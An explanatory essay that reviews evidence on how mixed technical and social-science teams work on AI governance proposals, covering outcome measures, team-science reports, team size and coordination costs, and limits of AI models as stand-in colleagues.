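# What makes technical and social science collaborations on AI governance productive

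## What these collaborations do and how to judge them

AI governance consists of the laws, rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is also a research field, and many of its questions require knowledge from more than one discipline. Machine learning researchers, who design and test AI systems, increasingly work on these questions with lawyers, economists, political scientists and sociologists. A mixed team is a research team with at least one member from machine learning or computer science and at least one from law, policy, social science or the humanities.

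These collaborations usually produce a governance proposal, which is a specific recommendation for a law, rule, standard or institution. One example is a rule that a company must test a large AI model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, before releasing it. A team could draft the rule, write a standard for running the tests so that two laboratories get comparable results, or devise the evaluation method, meaning the tasks and the scoring. It could also produce a risk assessment, which estimates which harms are likely and serious enough to test for, or an institutional design, which sets out who receives the results, who may check them and who can stop a release.

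Even defining a "large" AI model takes more than one kind of knowledge. One way is to set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An engineer treats the threshold as a quantity to log during training, a lawyer uses it to determine which companies the law binds, and a legislator may see it as a promise to leave small firms alone. Such a threshold is a boundary object, meaning a document, measure or concept that several groups can use together while each understands it somewhat differently.

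### What each side brings

The machine learning researcher on the testing project knows whether a test for a given ability exists, how much scores change when testers try harder, and whether a developer could train a model to pass without making it safer. The lawyer knows what would count as a "release" and what record a regulator would need if a company sued. An economist can estimate the cost of compliance, and a political scientist can say who would oppose the bill. Sociologists tend to ask what people do with a system once they have it.

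*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), a brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes a good case of that last kind. SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital, uses machine learning to help clinicians identify sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic skill of physicians. Researchers who studied the program in use found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of operating it and interpreting its output, which the designers had not considered. The system worked partly because of adjustments that staff made along the way. Testing the model before release would not have revealed any of this.

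Chen and Metcalf treat such analysis as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to establish whether the code works and whether it runs reliably in the laboratory. Their brief argues for a position, though, and uses cases to illustrate it. The cases show that social research can catch things engineers miss, but not how often it does.

How much social content belongs in a rule is a political question. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, two committees of the European Parliament proposed that AI standards should also take account of risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society. The proposal failed, and Chen and Metcalf point out that the final text focuses on technical standards.

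### Side by side or combined

A team can include all of these people and never combine what they know. Multidisciplinary research adds together separate contributions from each discipline, while interdisciplinary research merges them. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) illustrates the difference with two excavations of ancient Maya sites. At Seibal in Guatemala, specialists studied the plaster, animal bone, ceramics and stone tools separately, at a time when archaeologists often published such work as appendixes or separate chapters. At Copan in Honduras, researchers combined evidence from inscriptions, skeletons, bone chemistry and ceramics to explain how the city's ruling dynasty rose.

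A project on a legal duty to test AI models could be multidisciplinary or interdisciplinary. In a multidisciplinary project, the computer scientist writes a chapter surveying existing tests and the lawyer writes one on the regulator's powers, and both may be excellent. In an interdisciplinary project, the lawyer learns that a score depends on how hard the testers tried, and so drafts the duty to cover how much effort a company must put into testing as well as the score its model gets. The lawyer would probably not have thought of that clause alone, and the computer scientist would not have known how to write it. This is integration, which means combining knowledge from several fields into one result that none of them would have reached alone.

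Labels are a poor guide to whether a collaboration has integrated its disciplines. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) notes that researchers use "multidisciplinary", "interdisciplinary" and "transdisciplinary" (for work that goes beyond existing disciplines to build new concepts) almost interchangeably. Its definition of interdisciplinary research covers concepts that are "blended or juxtaposed", which comes close to including work that only places disciplines side by side.

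Who writes the proposal is a separate matter. The core team is the few people who set the question and do the writing, as distinct from the specialists they consult. Consultation is cheap. It keeps down coordination costs, the time, effort and lost output that go into dividing work, sharing knowledge and keeping a team aligned. But an expert whom a project engages only briefly may not feel invested in it, the National Research Council warns, and a consultant mostly answers the questions that the core team thought to ask. Joint authorship is no guarantee of integration either, since two authors can split a report down the middle and never read each other's half. Some teams include a translator, a member who knows two fields well enough to explain each to the other. (The National Academies use "research translator" for a different job, that of carrying findings out to the people who will apply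 them.)

### Seven outcomes that can come apart

Whether a team is productive depends on what one counts. Its host institution (the university, think tank, company, government body or appointed panel where it works) usually has a view on this. A university department may count papers, while a think tank's funders may care more about whether a minister's staff read them. The table lists possible measures, roughly in order from what a team controls most to what it controls least, with the testing duty as the example.

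| Outcome | What it means | How a team can get this far and fail at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The team publishes its research | The legal and technical chapters rest on different ideas of what a "test" is, and nobody has noticed |
| Integration | The work combines several fields into one result that none would have reached alone | The combined scheme depends on a test that nobody knows how to build |
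| Technical grounding | Existing or soon available methods are enough to define, measure and carry out what the proposal requires | The scheme needs a new agency that the legislature will not fund |
| Political feasibility | Those with the power to adopt and enforce the proposal would probably do so within a stated period | The team publishes a month after the drafting committee has finished |
| Uptake | Policymakers use the research, in anything from a citation in a report to wording in a law | A ministry cites the paper, then writes a different rule |
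| Adoption | The proposal, or a recognisable part of it, becomes a binding rule or official practice | Companies run the tests, file the results and release the same models as before |
| Effect in the world | The rule changes how people build or use AI in the way its authors intended | |

These stages don't have to happen in order. A team inside a ministry can get its rule adopted without publishing anything, and a legislature can adopt a rule that no engineer knows how to carry out. Success at a late stage therefore does not show that the earlier ones succeeded.

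Crop breeding provides a real example from another field. Before the 1990s, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico bred new crops in laboratories and greenhouses, to keep the science rigorous, and then handed them to farmers. According to the National Research Council, some of the crops lacked qualities the farmers wanted and did not fit the way they managed their fields, so they did not spread widely. The centre later brought farmers into the research and had much more success. The earlier plant science was sound, but its results did not suit the people who had to use them. For a governance proposal, those people are legislators, regulators and the companies that must comply.

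The last step can also fail, and the damage may then be worse because the rule already binds people. In 2016 the US Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and makes them log their activities. Vendors promised less wasted time, and many policymakers wanted less fraud. The law required the system to be "minimally burdensome", but federal agencies gave the states little guidance, and intrusive designs followed. Much of an aide's work cannot be divided into discrete tasks. Judged only by adoption, the mandate was a complete success, but Chen and Metcalf conclude that the app made care worse and that aides felt burdened and watched. They draw on a study by a colleague at their own institute and give no figures on fraud, so the mandate may have reduced fraud while defeating another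 of its aims.

### What the National Academies reports cover

The study of how researchers work together is called the "science of team science". *The Science of Team Science* (Hall, Vogel and colleagues, 2018) traces the field to a 2006 conference at the US National Institutes of Health. The field's standard reference works are two reports by expert committees of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The first appeared in 2015 under the name of the National Research Council. The National Science Foundation requested it, and the publisher Elsevier provided some of the money. Its 13 conclusions and nine recommendations cover choosing, training and leading a team, working at a distance, and what universities and funders can do to help. The second, published in 2025, was written because 17 parts of the National Institutes of Health and the W. M. Keck Foundation wanted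 an update. It adds a good deal on remote work and evaluation.

Much of the evidence in both reports comes from outside science. The National Research Council's 2015 committee relied heavily on research into military, industrial development, sales and professional sports teams, and said openly that it assumed the findings carry over to science teams. In 2025 the National Academies committee still found the literature on science teams limited, and wrote that much of the support for recommended practices "remains anecdotal or correlational". This is partly because scientists are busy, belong to several teams at once and sometimes distrust surveys and interviews. The committee also found that few funders pay for this kind of study.

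Existing quantitative work leans towards the first row of the table. Hall and colleagues screened 3,743 articles and kept 109 quantitative or mixed-methods studies of science teams from 2006 to 2016. More than three quarters of these reused existing data, and 62 percent used publication data, which reveal little beyond output and citations. The measures are also weak. A 2019 review, *Measuring quality and outcomes of research collaborations*, found 89 measures of what collaborations produce, many of them simple counts. Only 15 came with any statistic on validity, meaning whether the measure captures what it is supposed to.

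The National Academies' 2025 report barely covers policy proposals. It lists publications, patents, grants and educational outcomes among the things a team might produce. Its chapter on evaluation mentions influence on policy briefly, mostly as something difficult to assess, because the effects may take years to appear and it is unclear who should track them. Databases of citations in policy documents now catch some of these effects. The report discusses AI chiefly as a tool that teams might use. So anyone who applies these findings to AI governance is often assuming that results from studies of soldiers and salespeople hold for scientists, and that what helps teams produce scientific papers also helps them produce rules.

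### Teams choose their members and their topics

Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether mixing disciplines improves a team's work. Managers typically assign business employees to teams, but scientists often choose which teams to join, like "free agents" in the National Research Council's phrase, and have a say in the topic. If mixed teams do better than others, the mixing may be the cause, or their people and topics may have been more promising from the start.

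A finding in Hall and colleagues' review shows how hard it is to tell whether collaboration improves research. When clinicians wrote a medical paper with a basic scientist, it had a better chance of getting into a high-impact journal than one they wrote by themselves. The basic scientists may have improved the papers, but they may also join only when the question is already a good one, or the questions that need them may be the sort that prestigious journals tend to publish. Some of the research in the same review also finds cross-disciplinary teams more common in applied areas than in basic ones, so a comparison of mixed and single-discipline teams is partly a comparison of subjects.

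In AI governance, political connections could likewise explain both why a team is mixed and why its proposal succeeds. A think tank with friends in a ministry can more easily recruit a well-known computer scientist and get its proposal into a bill. An observer who sees only the mixed team and the successful proposal will credit the computer scientist.

Careful comparisons remove some of this bias. The National Research Council describes a study that compared tobacco researchers in large transdisciplinary centres with grant holders who worked on the same topics in smaller teams. That controls for topic, but not for who got into the centres. Assigning people to teams at random would control for both, and in 2015 the National Research Council called for experiments with control conditions and for comparisons of self-assembled and assigned teams. Such trials are possible in this field. *A randomized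 controlled trial of a team science intervention* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) tested a programme meant to make early-career scholars readier to collaborate. But a trial of training cannot settle whether a governance team needs a lawyer in its core team, which would require a trial that assigned lawyers to some teams and not to others.

The National Research Council found little research on collaborations that failed, and teams that break up before publishing don't appear in publication databases. If mixed teams break up more often than others, which is plausible because they have much more to agree on, studies of published work will make them look better than they are.

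## Deciding whether a project needs a mixed team

A mixed team takes more effort to coordinate than a team from one discipline, and the extra effort is worthwhile only if the mixed team produces something the other would miss. In AI research, advocates of mixed teams usually say that these teams give more attention to society. This claim is partly about what teams write, so researchers can check that part against published papers.

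### Who writes about social questions

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analysed 101,919 papers posted on the open repository arXiv between 2014 and 2024. The papers came from the categories for artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

The study classified authors by sorting their earlier publications into computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90 percent of publications in one group got that label, and everyone else got two labels. A team counted as computer-science-only if no author had any other label, and as a team with social scientists or humanists if at least one author had that label and none had a natural science label. The second category can include teams that are not mixed in the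 usual sense, because a computer scientist with one paper in eight on social science gets both labels, and one such author is enough to make a team "interdisciplinary."

The measure of content is "societal orientation", meaning that ethical values or societal concerns enter into a paper's motivation, design or stated outcomes. Two research assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences as societal or not, one of the authors settled their disagreements, and the team trained a classifier on the result. The team then ran the classifier on abstracts, introductions and conclusions, but extraction failed for 86 percent of the abstracts, so the measure rests mostly on introductions and conclusions. On test sentences the classifier had an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, so it missed few societal sentences and wrongly labelled few others as societal. For a second measure, a language model extracted each paper's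 main research question and the classifier classified it as societal or not.

Teams with social scientists or humanists wrote the most about society. About 35 percent of their papers had a societal research question, compared with 8 percent of papers from computer-science-only teams. The table shows the sentence-level results, first as simple averages and then as differences from computer-science-only teams, controlling for year, subfield, team size and article length.

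| Team | Societal sentences (average) | Difference after controls | Same difference, 80 percent rule for labelling authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 7.8% | | |
| With natural scientists or medical researchers | 13.2% | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| With social scientists or humanists | 20.9% | 5.6 points | 2.7 points |
| All three groups | 12.5% | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |

The raw gap between teams with social scientists and computer-science-only teams is 13 points, but the controls remove more than half of it. Much of the gap probably reflects where these teams publish, since almost anyone who posts in "computers and society" writes about society. The gap halves again when an author needs only 80 percent of publications in one group to get a single label. Markus and colleagues call this a minor variation, which seems to understate it. The gap runs in the same direction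 in every version of the analysis, but its size depends a good deal on how one classifies authors.

Computer-science-only teams wrote 49.0 percent of all societal sentences in 2014 and 71.2 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent, and their share of societal research questions fell from 28.5 to 5.8 percent. Part of this decline occurred because these teams also wrote a smaller share of all papers. But computer-science-only teams did not become more common, so their larger share of societal sentences must have come from the content of their papers.

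One sentence in the paper gives the share of interdisciplinary teams as "about 75%" throughout the decade, but that figure is almost certainly the share of computer-science-only teams. According to the caption of the accompanying chart, computer-science-only teams were the majority every year. Every type of interdisciplinary team averaged at least 12.5 percent societal sentences. If interdisciplinary teams had written three quarters of the papers, computer-science-only teams could have produced only about 17 percent of the societal sentences, assuming papers of similar length. If computer-science-only teams wrote three quarters of the papers, that figure rises to about 65 percent, which fits the reported range of 49 to 71. The paper also gives 26 percent as the societal share of all sentences, which looks like another slip because it is higher than the average for any type of team.

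The classifier counts mentions. The instructions to the research assistants allowed even a brief reference to qualify, such as the use of political tweets as data, and the measure doesn't account for the position a paper takes. A thoughtful analysis of hate speech law and a passing remark about hate speech in an introduction can get the same score per sentence. Markus and colleagues also didn't look at whether anyone in government used the papers. Their data leave out most of what lawyers and political scientists write about AI, because they tend to publish in their own fields' journals. The results are good evidence about which teams raise social subjects in technical papers, but they don't show which teams write sound proposals.

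### Which research policymakers cite

Citations in policy documents are closer to what a governance team wants. Campbell, Pinheiro and Vignola-Gagné (2021), in *A large-scale validation of the relationship between cross-disciplinary research and its uptake*, studied publications from projects funded by two large European Union research programmes, FP7 and Horizon 2020. They measured disciplinary diversity by the fields of a paper's authors and by the fields of the works it cites, and searched a database of policy documents for mentions of each paper.

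Papers by authors from more varied disciplines were more likely to be cited in policy documents. Citing work from varied disciplines helped, if at all, only on papers with few authors. This is the most direct evidence in this area for putting people from different fields on a team rather than having people from one field read widely.

The link between mixed teams and policy citations is not enough to show that mixed teams change policy. Mixed teams had better odds of being cited, but only about 6 percent of the publications had any policy citation, according to Overton, the company that runs the database. The citations came from scientific advice documents, not from legislative or executive records, so the finding is about what advisers read. Topic may also explain part of the link, because a project on flood defences is more likely than one on particle physics both to recruit several disciplines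 and to interest a ministry.

Papers on COVID-19 show a similar pattern, though it concerns the fields a paper cites rather than the fields its authors come from. Among 159,957 journal papers from 2020 and 2021, those that cited a wider range of fields were more likely to be cited in policy documents. This held among papers from the same field and month, after controlling for team size, academic citations, reference list length and journal standing. The chance of a policy citation rises by about 8 percentage points for each full unit on a standard diversity index, but the index runs only from zero to one, so real papers differ by much less than a unit. The link does not appear in the humanities or in the natural sciences outside medicine. A lone author who cites widely can also score as high on this index as a team from six departments, and governments relied unusually heavily on new science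 in those two years.

### AI specialists on medical teams

The pandemic also produced a large natural sample of teams that included AI researchers. Abbonato, Bianchini and colleagues (*Interdisciplinary Research in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) studied about 15,000 papers that applied AI to COVID-19, on subjects from chest scans to contact tracing. They examined which teams' papers attracted academic citations, online attention and citations from a wide range of fields, but did not measure whether the papers were used in policy.

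Abbonato and colleagues found that having an AI researcher on the team made no clear difference to citations and went with less online attention. The more of a team's past work was on AI, the fewer citations its papers got. Their model predicts about 20 percent fewer citations for a team that had published only on AI than for an otherwise similar team with no AI papers. The exception was teams with an AI researcher from the most-cited tenth, which got about 60 percent more citations, though a famous name attracts citations whatever the paper contains. Varied references went with more citations on three of four measures. The researchers conclude that the knowledge a paper draws on matters more than who is on the team.

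That conclusion gives weaker guidance than it seems to on whether to recruit a colleague from another field. The main measure of team diversity calculates how far apart the journals of each author's three most recent papers are, then averages this over the team. A radiologist who publishes only on radiology and a computer scientist who publishes only on computer vision would get a low score, although together they are clearly a mixed team. Teams score high when each member publishes across fields. The finding that such teams got fewer citations therefore applies more to teams of people who each span fields than to teams that combine specialists. On a different measure of team diversity, diverse teams got more citations, and on all four measures they reached a wider spread of fields.

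This helps explain why Campbell and colleagues found that author diversity mattered more than references, while Abbonato and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups measured different things about authors and followed different outcomes. The policy outcome is the relevant one for a governance team, which somewhat favours mixing authors. Both studies support reading and using work from other fields, which takes little effort and rarely hurts.

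### Can a technical team do the social part itself?

There is a serious case that a technical team can handle the social side of a project without social scientists. Computer scientists already write most of the social content in technical AI research, even on subjects where one would expect them to need help. When Markus and colleagues looked at papers on gender and race, mixed teams had the highest average relevance to the topic, but computer-science-only teams had written the largest number of highly relevant papers. Engineers can also read published social science. A team that does this avoids the coordination costs of a joint project, and its members avoid the drop in output that some studies find when individual scientists work across fields. It also knows from the start which requirements a developer could meet. And some people classified as computer scientists are effectively social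 scientists who built their careers on computational methods.

Markus and colleagues, two of whom work in a political science department, agree that this point has merit. They tell fellow social scientists that raising social questions is no longer enough and that they must offer something the technical teams lack.

In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a Data & Society brief, Oduro and Kneese explain that people use AI systems inside institutions, where some people have power over others and customs decide what happens to a machine's output. An engineer will not see these things by examining the system. Their clearest example comes from US government investigations of two crashes involving self-driving cars. Both cars had appropriate technical safety measures, but the crashes happened because the human operators seldom used them or used them hesitantly. A rule requiring better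 safety equipment would not have fixed this problem.

Oduro and Kneese also point to the methods that social scientists bring. Researchers worked with community organisations on large audits, supported by the US housing department, to find out whether landlords and estate agents discriminated against Black tenants and buyers. Computer scientists do not normally learn to run such studies, and Oduro and Kneese want similar ones for the algorithms that now help decide who gets a home. *Drivers and Barriers to SSHA Impact* (2025), a review of 71 studies on the social sciences, humanities and arts in policymaking, adds that these disciplines help public bodies choose between competing values and understand a policy's historical context, which more data will not do.

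Engineers' well-meant efforts have also had mixed results. Some large AI conferences began asking authors to write about the social impact of their work, but earlier research that Markus and colleagues review found that many skipped this or wrote very little, and that those who did write often focused on benefits. Many computer scientists said they did not know how to approach the task.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) supports the critics less than it seems to. It covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, like medical and financial settings, persuasion or misinformation.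 But the share was just 6 percent at the universities, which have plenty of social scientists. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and outsiders' lack of access to data on how people use the systems, neither of which would be fixed by adding a sociologist to the team.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because their evidence is about different tasks. Computer scientists can choose a social topic and read up on it. The cases on the other side involve facts that nobody had written down until someone went and looked, such as what the operators in the cars were doing. Governance proposals often depend on such facts, for instance how an agency's inspectors spend their week or what a company's lawyers will advise once the rule is in force. When they do, reading is a poor substitute for a colleague who knows the facts or can find them out. Neither side has data on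 how often proposals depend on facts of this kind.

### An AI model in place of the colleague

A team without a lawyer can now ask an AI model about the law cheaply and at any time. Whether this can replace a lawyer on the team depends on the work the team needs done. Much of a consultant's work is explaining, which models do well. Judging whether a proposal is promising or just well written is harder.

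Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this for research on AI safety. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Using only scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, Baig and colleagues built 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost every model was within two standard deviations of guessing, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, were near chance.

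The comparison somewhat favors the humans because, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of its authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Among strongly confident judgments after discussion, agreement was 68 percent, rising to 77 percent when only pairs with a clear difference in score were kept. Agreement does not show that the researchers were right, but these figures suggest that a good part of a colleague's value lies in discussion, which a team loses if it sends off a question and accepts the answer without debate.

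In another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later published in the same areas. The agents again fell well short of the researchers, and they had more trouble turning a field's future directions into concrete approaches than finding those directions.

Both tests concern technical research, and neither includes a governance proposal. *TASTE* is probably the closest parallel to governance work, because the merits of a law, like those of much safety research, are hard to measure and show up late. If so, a team can use a model to learn the basics of another field, list objections to a draft and prepare better questions for a specialist, but it should not let the model decide which of two drafts a regulator could enforce. A model also cannot describe what nurses or inspectors do all day if nobody has recorded it.

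### Working alone, consulting or forming a joint team

No trial has compared these choices for governance projects, so this procedure is a matter of judgment. The person planning the project starts with a one-page draft of the proposal, which can be rough, marks every claim that would make the proposal fail if it were false, and notes which field could disprove each one. For each claim outside the team's field, the planner also considers whether the team could state the question precisely enough for a specialist to answer, and whether a surprising answer would change a detail or the whole design.

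If all the marked claims belong to one field, the team should work alone. Suppose computer scientists want to know how much a model's score on a safety test rises when testers get more time and better tools. Regulators may badly need the answer, but finding it is a matter of measurement, so a lawyer on the team would have little to do. Similarly, a lawyer can work out alone whether an existing statute lets a regulator demand test records from a company. A team working alone can still read widely and have someone from another field look at the draft.

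Consultation works well when the team can describe what it doesn't know. Lawyers drafting a duty to report serious AI incidents, for example, might need to know how long companies keep the records that an investigator would use. An engineer who runs AI systems can tell them in an afternoon, and they can then correct a deadline in the draft. To find problems they didn't think to ask about, the lawyers should show the engineer the whole draft and ask what is wrong with it, early enough that they are still willing to rewrite most of it.

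A mixed team is worthwhile when the answer in one field keeps changing the question in another. Suppose a rule requires a human to review decisions by an AI system that screens welfare claims. A computer scientist can make the system flag doubtful cases. But a sociologist who watches the caseworkers may find that they approve whatever is on the screen when they fall behind, so better flags would achieve little. The rule might then need to limit caseloads, which raises the legal question of whether the regulator has any power over staffing. If it doesn't, the computer scientist would need to find out whether the system can hold doubtful cases until someone has time to review them. Consulting the specialists separately works poorly here because each one's findings would change the question another had already answered.

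When it is unclear whether a project needs a co-author from the other field or only a consultant, it is usually better to start with a consultant, since promoting a consultant to co-author is easier than removing a co-author. The time to promote the consultant is when one of their answers leads the team to rewrite its research question and not just a clause. If the team waits until the design is settled, the new co-author can only comment on it, as a consultant would.

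## Choosing the team's size and number of institutions

After deciding on a mixed team, a planner has to choose how many people to invite and from how many institutions. A duty to test AI models involves so many fields that a dozen people at four or five institutions could each contribute something. But they would also have to keep track of one another's work, and the effort this takes grows faster than the team.

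### How coordination costs build up

Larger teams are harder to coordinate partly because they contain more pairs of people who may need to talk. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people make 3 pairs, five make 10 and eight make 28. This growth is quadratic, so doubling a team roughly quadruples its pairs. *Science Policy Research Report* (Cummings, 2018), a review for research funders of studies on team size, incorrectly describes the growth as exponential. The formula gives the maximum number of pairs who need to talk, because two members whose tasks don't affect each other have no need to. In a team writing a single proposal, many tasks do affect each other. If the engineer changes what counts as a test, the lawyer has to redraft the duty and the economist has to estimate its cost again.

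Distance makes it harder to keep each pair of collaborators aligned. Colleagues who share a corridor learn a good deal without trying, such as that a test has stopped working. According to earlier research listed in Cummings's slides *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), people who work apart talk informally less, know less about what the others are doing, wait longer for one another and misunderstand each other more. They also have less common ground, meaning knowledge that both people have and know they share. An engineer may drop a test from the plan and assume everyone has heard, while a lawyer in another city spends a week drafting a clause about it.

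Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013) argue in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* that differences among members can also weaken their identification with the group. They expected this to do the most damage in larger groups, where motivating people and coordinating their tasks takes more effort. For example, a team of thirteen may take longer than a team of five to notice that its economist has stopped replying, and by then the economist's department may have given them other work.

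Each institution adds its own calendar and rules. Cummings's slides list semesters and quarters, ethics review, licensing and patent agreements, overhead charges and promotion criteria. He labelled this list work in progress, so these are suspected causes whose effects he had not yet measured. In AI governance work, a team that wants to interview regulators may need two ethics boards to approve the same questions, and the second board may ask for changes after the interviews have begun.

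### Four studies of funded projects

The best evidence on how these difficulties affect research teams comes from a series of studies by Cummings and Sara Kiesler. *Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (2005) examined 62 collaborations that a US National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose principal investigators came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with investigators at more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes.

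*Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, an earlier version of the paper, attributed the problems to geographic dispersion, while the published version refers to multi-university projects. The difference matters when deciding whether to form a team across two universities in the same city. Such a team would do nearly as well as one at a single university if distance causes the problems, but not if clashing rules do. We can't tell which is the cause just by counting the universities in each project.

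Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. Projects had better outcomes (new knowledge, tools and student training) when their investigators divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities did less of this coordinating, although they needed more of it, and had fewer outcomes. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, insufficient coordination explained the link between more universities and fewer outcomes.

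This is encouraging, because a team can change how it coordinates more easily than where its members work. But the causal direction is uncertain, because investigators may stop meeting when a project is going badly. Cummings himself rates both studies as weak evidence of cause and effect. He also reports that panels were more likely to fund larger proposals with more universities, among proposals that reviewers had rated equally good. If panels favour such proposals, the funded multi-university projects will on average be slightly weaker ideas, and some of their later disappointments will be unrelated to coordination.

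Cummings and Kiesler's *Who collaborates successfully?* (2008) covers 3,911 pairs of collaborators within projects. Pairs who had worked together on an earlier project had stronger working ties, and distance and differences of discipline hurt them less. Some of this must be selection, since people who got on badly the first time rarely sign up for a second project. Whatever the explanation, a pair that has already finished something together is a safer choice for a long-distance link in a new team.

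The 2013 study followed 549 research groups and compared their publications and citations before the projects began with those 5 to 9 years later. Larger groups were more productive. But the gain that went with each additional member shrank as the group became more varied, either in disciplines or in institutions. Researchers test for such a pattern with an interaction term. Without control variables, the regression looks like this:

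output = a + b × size + c × heterogeneity + d × (size × heterogeneity)

One more member is then worth b + d × heterogeneity. In these groups b was positive and d was negative, so an extra member comes with the full gain b when everyone shares a field and a university, and a smaller gain the more mixed the group is. An extra member would lower the total only if heterogeneity were high enough for d × heterogeneity to outweigh b. A negative d also does not mean that mixed groups produce less overall.

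The 2005 and 2013 findings on disciplines can both be true. The 2005 analysis compared projects with many and few disciplines, whatever their size, and found no harm from having more. The 2013 analysis compared the gain from enlarging a uniform group with the gain from enlarging a varied one, and found a smaller gain in the varied group. If variety does little harm in small groups and a lot in large ones, the average effect over all groups could be close to zero. The outcomes also differ (investigators' own reports in 2005, publications and citations years later in 2013), and the 2005 analysis, with only 62 projects, could easily have missed a moderate harm. The natural reading is that adding a fourth discipline does little harm to a team of five but a lot to a team of fifteen. Having more institutions was associated with worse outcomes in all three studies.

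### Whether large teams do better work

In studies of millions of papers, larger teams generally do better. Cummings found no study in which larger science teams performed worse overall, and several in which they produced more papers, patents or citations. Smaller studies that asked people how the work went mostly found larger teams less well coordinated. When Cummings wrote, nobody had run a trial that randomly varied the size of science teams. He warns that counting a paper's authors misses members who left, so a paper with five authors could have had nine people working on it over time.

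Cummings's advice to a funder with $1.5 million, choosing between one team of 15 and three teams of five, depends on how closely members must work together. If they can work mostly independently, the large team will probably publish more. If they have to integrate work across disciplines or institutions, the three small teams probably will. A governance proposal nearly always requires this kind of integration, but Cummings is predicting the number of publications, not the quality of a rule.

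Researchers now dispute the well-known claim that small teams "disrupt" science while large ones develop existing ideas. The claim rests on an index that scores a paper as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing its references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, show that the score falls as a paper's reference list gets longer, and that larger teams cite more papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the index Huang and Xie propose instead labels almost every important paper as disruptive, including 106 of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams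 still produced more of the strongly developmental work. Until this dispute is settled, the claim is a poor basis for choosing a team's size. A governance team may in any case want to develop an existing idea, such as an inspection regime that already works in another industry.

*Synergy, not size* (2025) suggests that a team's size matters less than how effectively its members collaborate. It reports that a measure of this effectiveness accounted for 75 to 85 percent of the link between team size and disruption in most disciplines. Political science and sociology were among the exceptions, with effects running in opposite directions, so the finding is harder to apply to teams that recruit from those fields.

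### When a second person slows the work

*The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2020) avoided the selection problem by assigning people at random. Its 195 participants classified photographs from motion-triggered cameras in a national park in Mozambique. They first worked alone, some practising on a broad mix of animals and others on antelope species that are hard to tell apart. Then everyone classified antelope, either alone or in a pair.

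Pairs were slower than people working alone, whatever their training, and were not clearly more accurate on easier tasks such as spotting or counting animals. On the hardest task, identifying the species, pairs with one trained and one untrained member were more accurate than untrained people working alone or together. Pairs of trained people did no better than trained people working alone. By the end, trained people working alone had improved their accuracy by 40 percent over their starting level, compared with 24 percent for trained pairs, and they gave the most correct answers per minute.

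The experiment used one kind of task, which either member of a pair could have done alone. A clause that depends on both the law and the behaviour of a test is different, because it requires knowledge of both. Still, much of the work in a governance project is like the photograph task. One competent person can summarise a statute or run a standard evaluation, and adding a second from the same field mostly causes delay. The result for mixed pairs supports joint work on difficult judgements where one person knows something the other does not.

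### Whether distance still matters

The projects in the 2005 study predate widespread video calling, so the harm from distance may have disappeared since. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020. The share of papers that scored as disruptive fell from 28 percent for teams in the same place to 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Controlling for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors narrowed the gap to 20.4 versus 19.5 percent, so most of it reflects other differences between the teams. The study measures disruption with the index that Huang and Xie criticise, and the listed controls do not include the length of the reference list. A separate measure of breakthroughs showed a similar pattern.

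Their findings about who does what are more useful here and don't depend on the index. They used the contribution statements in 89,575 papers to compare the same scientists' roles in local and remote projects. Scientists helped conceive the research 63 percent of the time in local teams and 51 percent of the time in remote ones, but they were about as likely to perform experiments in either. Two authors were also less likely to conceive the research together if one was far more cited than the other, but only in remote teams.

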